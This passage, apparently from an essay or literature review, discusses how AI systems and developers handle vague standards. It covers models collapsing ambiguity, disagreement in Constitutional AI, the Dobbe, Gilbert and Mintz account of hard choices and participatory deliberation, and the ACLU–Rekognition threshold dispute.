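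People and institutions also often settle open terms. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that models do so on a much larger scale and that people are more likely to accept a model's polished answer as final. Courts and medical boards also have recognisable procedures and named members, and others can challenge their decisions. I think this last point matters most because it doesn't depend on how users feel about a model's prose.

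Gur-Arieh and colleagues use Constitutional AI as a case study. In this method, a model criticises its own answers using general written principles. When other researchers had a panel of models apply principles of this kind from Anthropic to a range of scenarios, the models disagreed about what would benefit humanity in 85% of the scenarios. Those researchers wanted to reduce the disagreement by refining the rules or restricting how models interpret them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead see the disagreement as a sign that several moral positions are reasonable, and they think full agreement might have been more worrying because it would have hidden the choice between them.

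We can't tell from the disagreement alone who is right. Rhodes found similar disagreement about regulations and blamed the models, and either explanation could produce a figure like 85%. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* is mainly conceptual, so it gives examples of these harms without measuring how common they are. It also accepts that models often have to choose one interpretation to be useful. A routing system that explained every borderline delay to every customer would be unbearable, but it could still record which cases it treated as borderline. That takes almost no extra work and lets somebody review the pattern later.

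### Deliberation by the people affected

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, connect theories of vagueness directly to the way developers build systems. They distinguish normative uncertainty, where a system has yet to learn what it needs in order to behave well, from normative indeterminacy, where there is no prior standard or agreement for it to learn. They then match each of three views of vagueness with the kind of feedback that its supporters tend to rely on:

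- Epistemicism goes with preference learning, because it assumes that there is a correct boundary to find.
- The view that no objective basis favours one boundary over another goes with refusal, meaning that people reject a system as unsuitable.
- The view that boundaries depend on each community's use of language goes with efforts to secure fair outcomes for different groups.

The comparison is helpful because it shows that a technical method can contain an assumption about what there is to learn. But the first match, between epistemicism and preference learning, is loose. Dobbe and colleagues write that, for an epistemicist, more information may help reveal where a boundary is. Williamson, however, thinks we cannot know the boundaries of vague words, so he would expect preference learning to show how people use "acceptable", not where its cut-off is. A developer can also learn preferences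 simply to predict what customers will say, without believing in hidden boundaries.

They argue that no single kind of feedback is enough, and that the people affected by a system should help set its standards. Developers would have to identify "hard choices", Chang's term for choices between options that are on a par, and give people ways to object throughout design, training and use. Dissent matters especially because it can show that the specification is wrong, whereas ordinary feedback mostly adjusts how the system behaves under that specification.

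An earlier version of *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) discusses a dispute about where to draw an exact line. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's face-recognition system Rekognition by comparing photographs of members of Congress with arrest photographs. The system wrongly matched some of the members, and 40% of those were people of colour, a disproportionate share. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold too low for such a sensitive task. Part of the dispute was about error rates, which tests can measure, but tests can't establish how many false matches are acceptable or whether Amazon, the police or the public should decide.

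An obvious objection to deliberation is that it also draws arbitrary lines. Suppose customers, couriers and managers agree on a 20-minute limit. A different group, or the same group on a different day, might have chosen 18. Nobody at the meeting could give a good reason for preferring 20 minutes to 19:50, and if the word "acceptable" left the limit open beforehand, the discussion didn't uncover a correct one.

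The objection is correct about the last few seconds, and perhaps the last few minutes. If that were all the company had to decide, tossing a coin would take less effort than a meeting and be just as fair. But a meeting can also settle questions on which people have reasons for their views. Couriers can explain that a 10-minute limit would make them drive dangerously. Customers can say that they mind cold food and not lateness, in which case the company should measure temperature. These reasons can rule out some limits and change what the limit applies to, even if they leave a range in which any choice would do.

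An arbitrary line can also be legitimate. Many countries let people vote at 18, and it would be hard to show that 18 is better than 18 years and one week. People accept the line because a legislature with the right to draw it did so openly and can change it. This reason justifies the procedure without implying that there was an exact age to discover, and it is close to the reply that Gur-Arieh and colleagues give about courts.

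That defence works only if the procedure is fair. Dobbe and colleagues recognise that the people involved have different interests and unequal power, and a company that runs its own consultation can choose whom to invite and what to ask. Customers and managers might agree on a 10-minute limit if no couriers were present, and the pedestrians on the faster road would probably be absent too.
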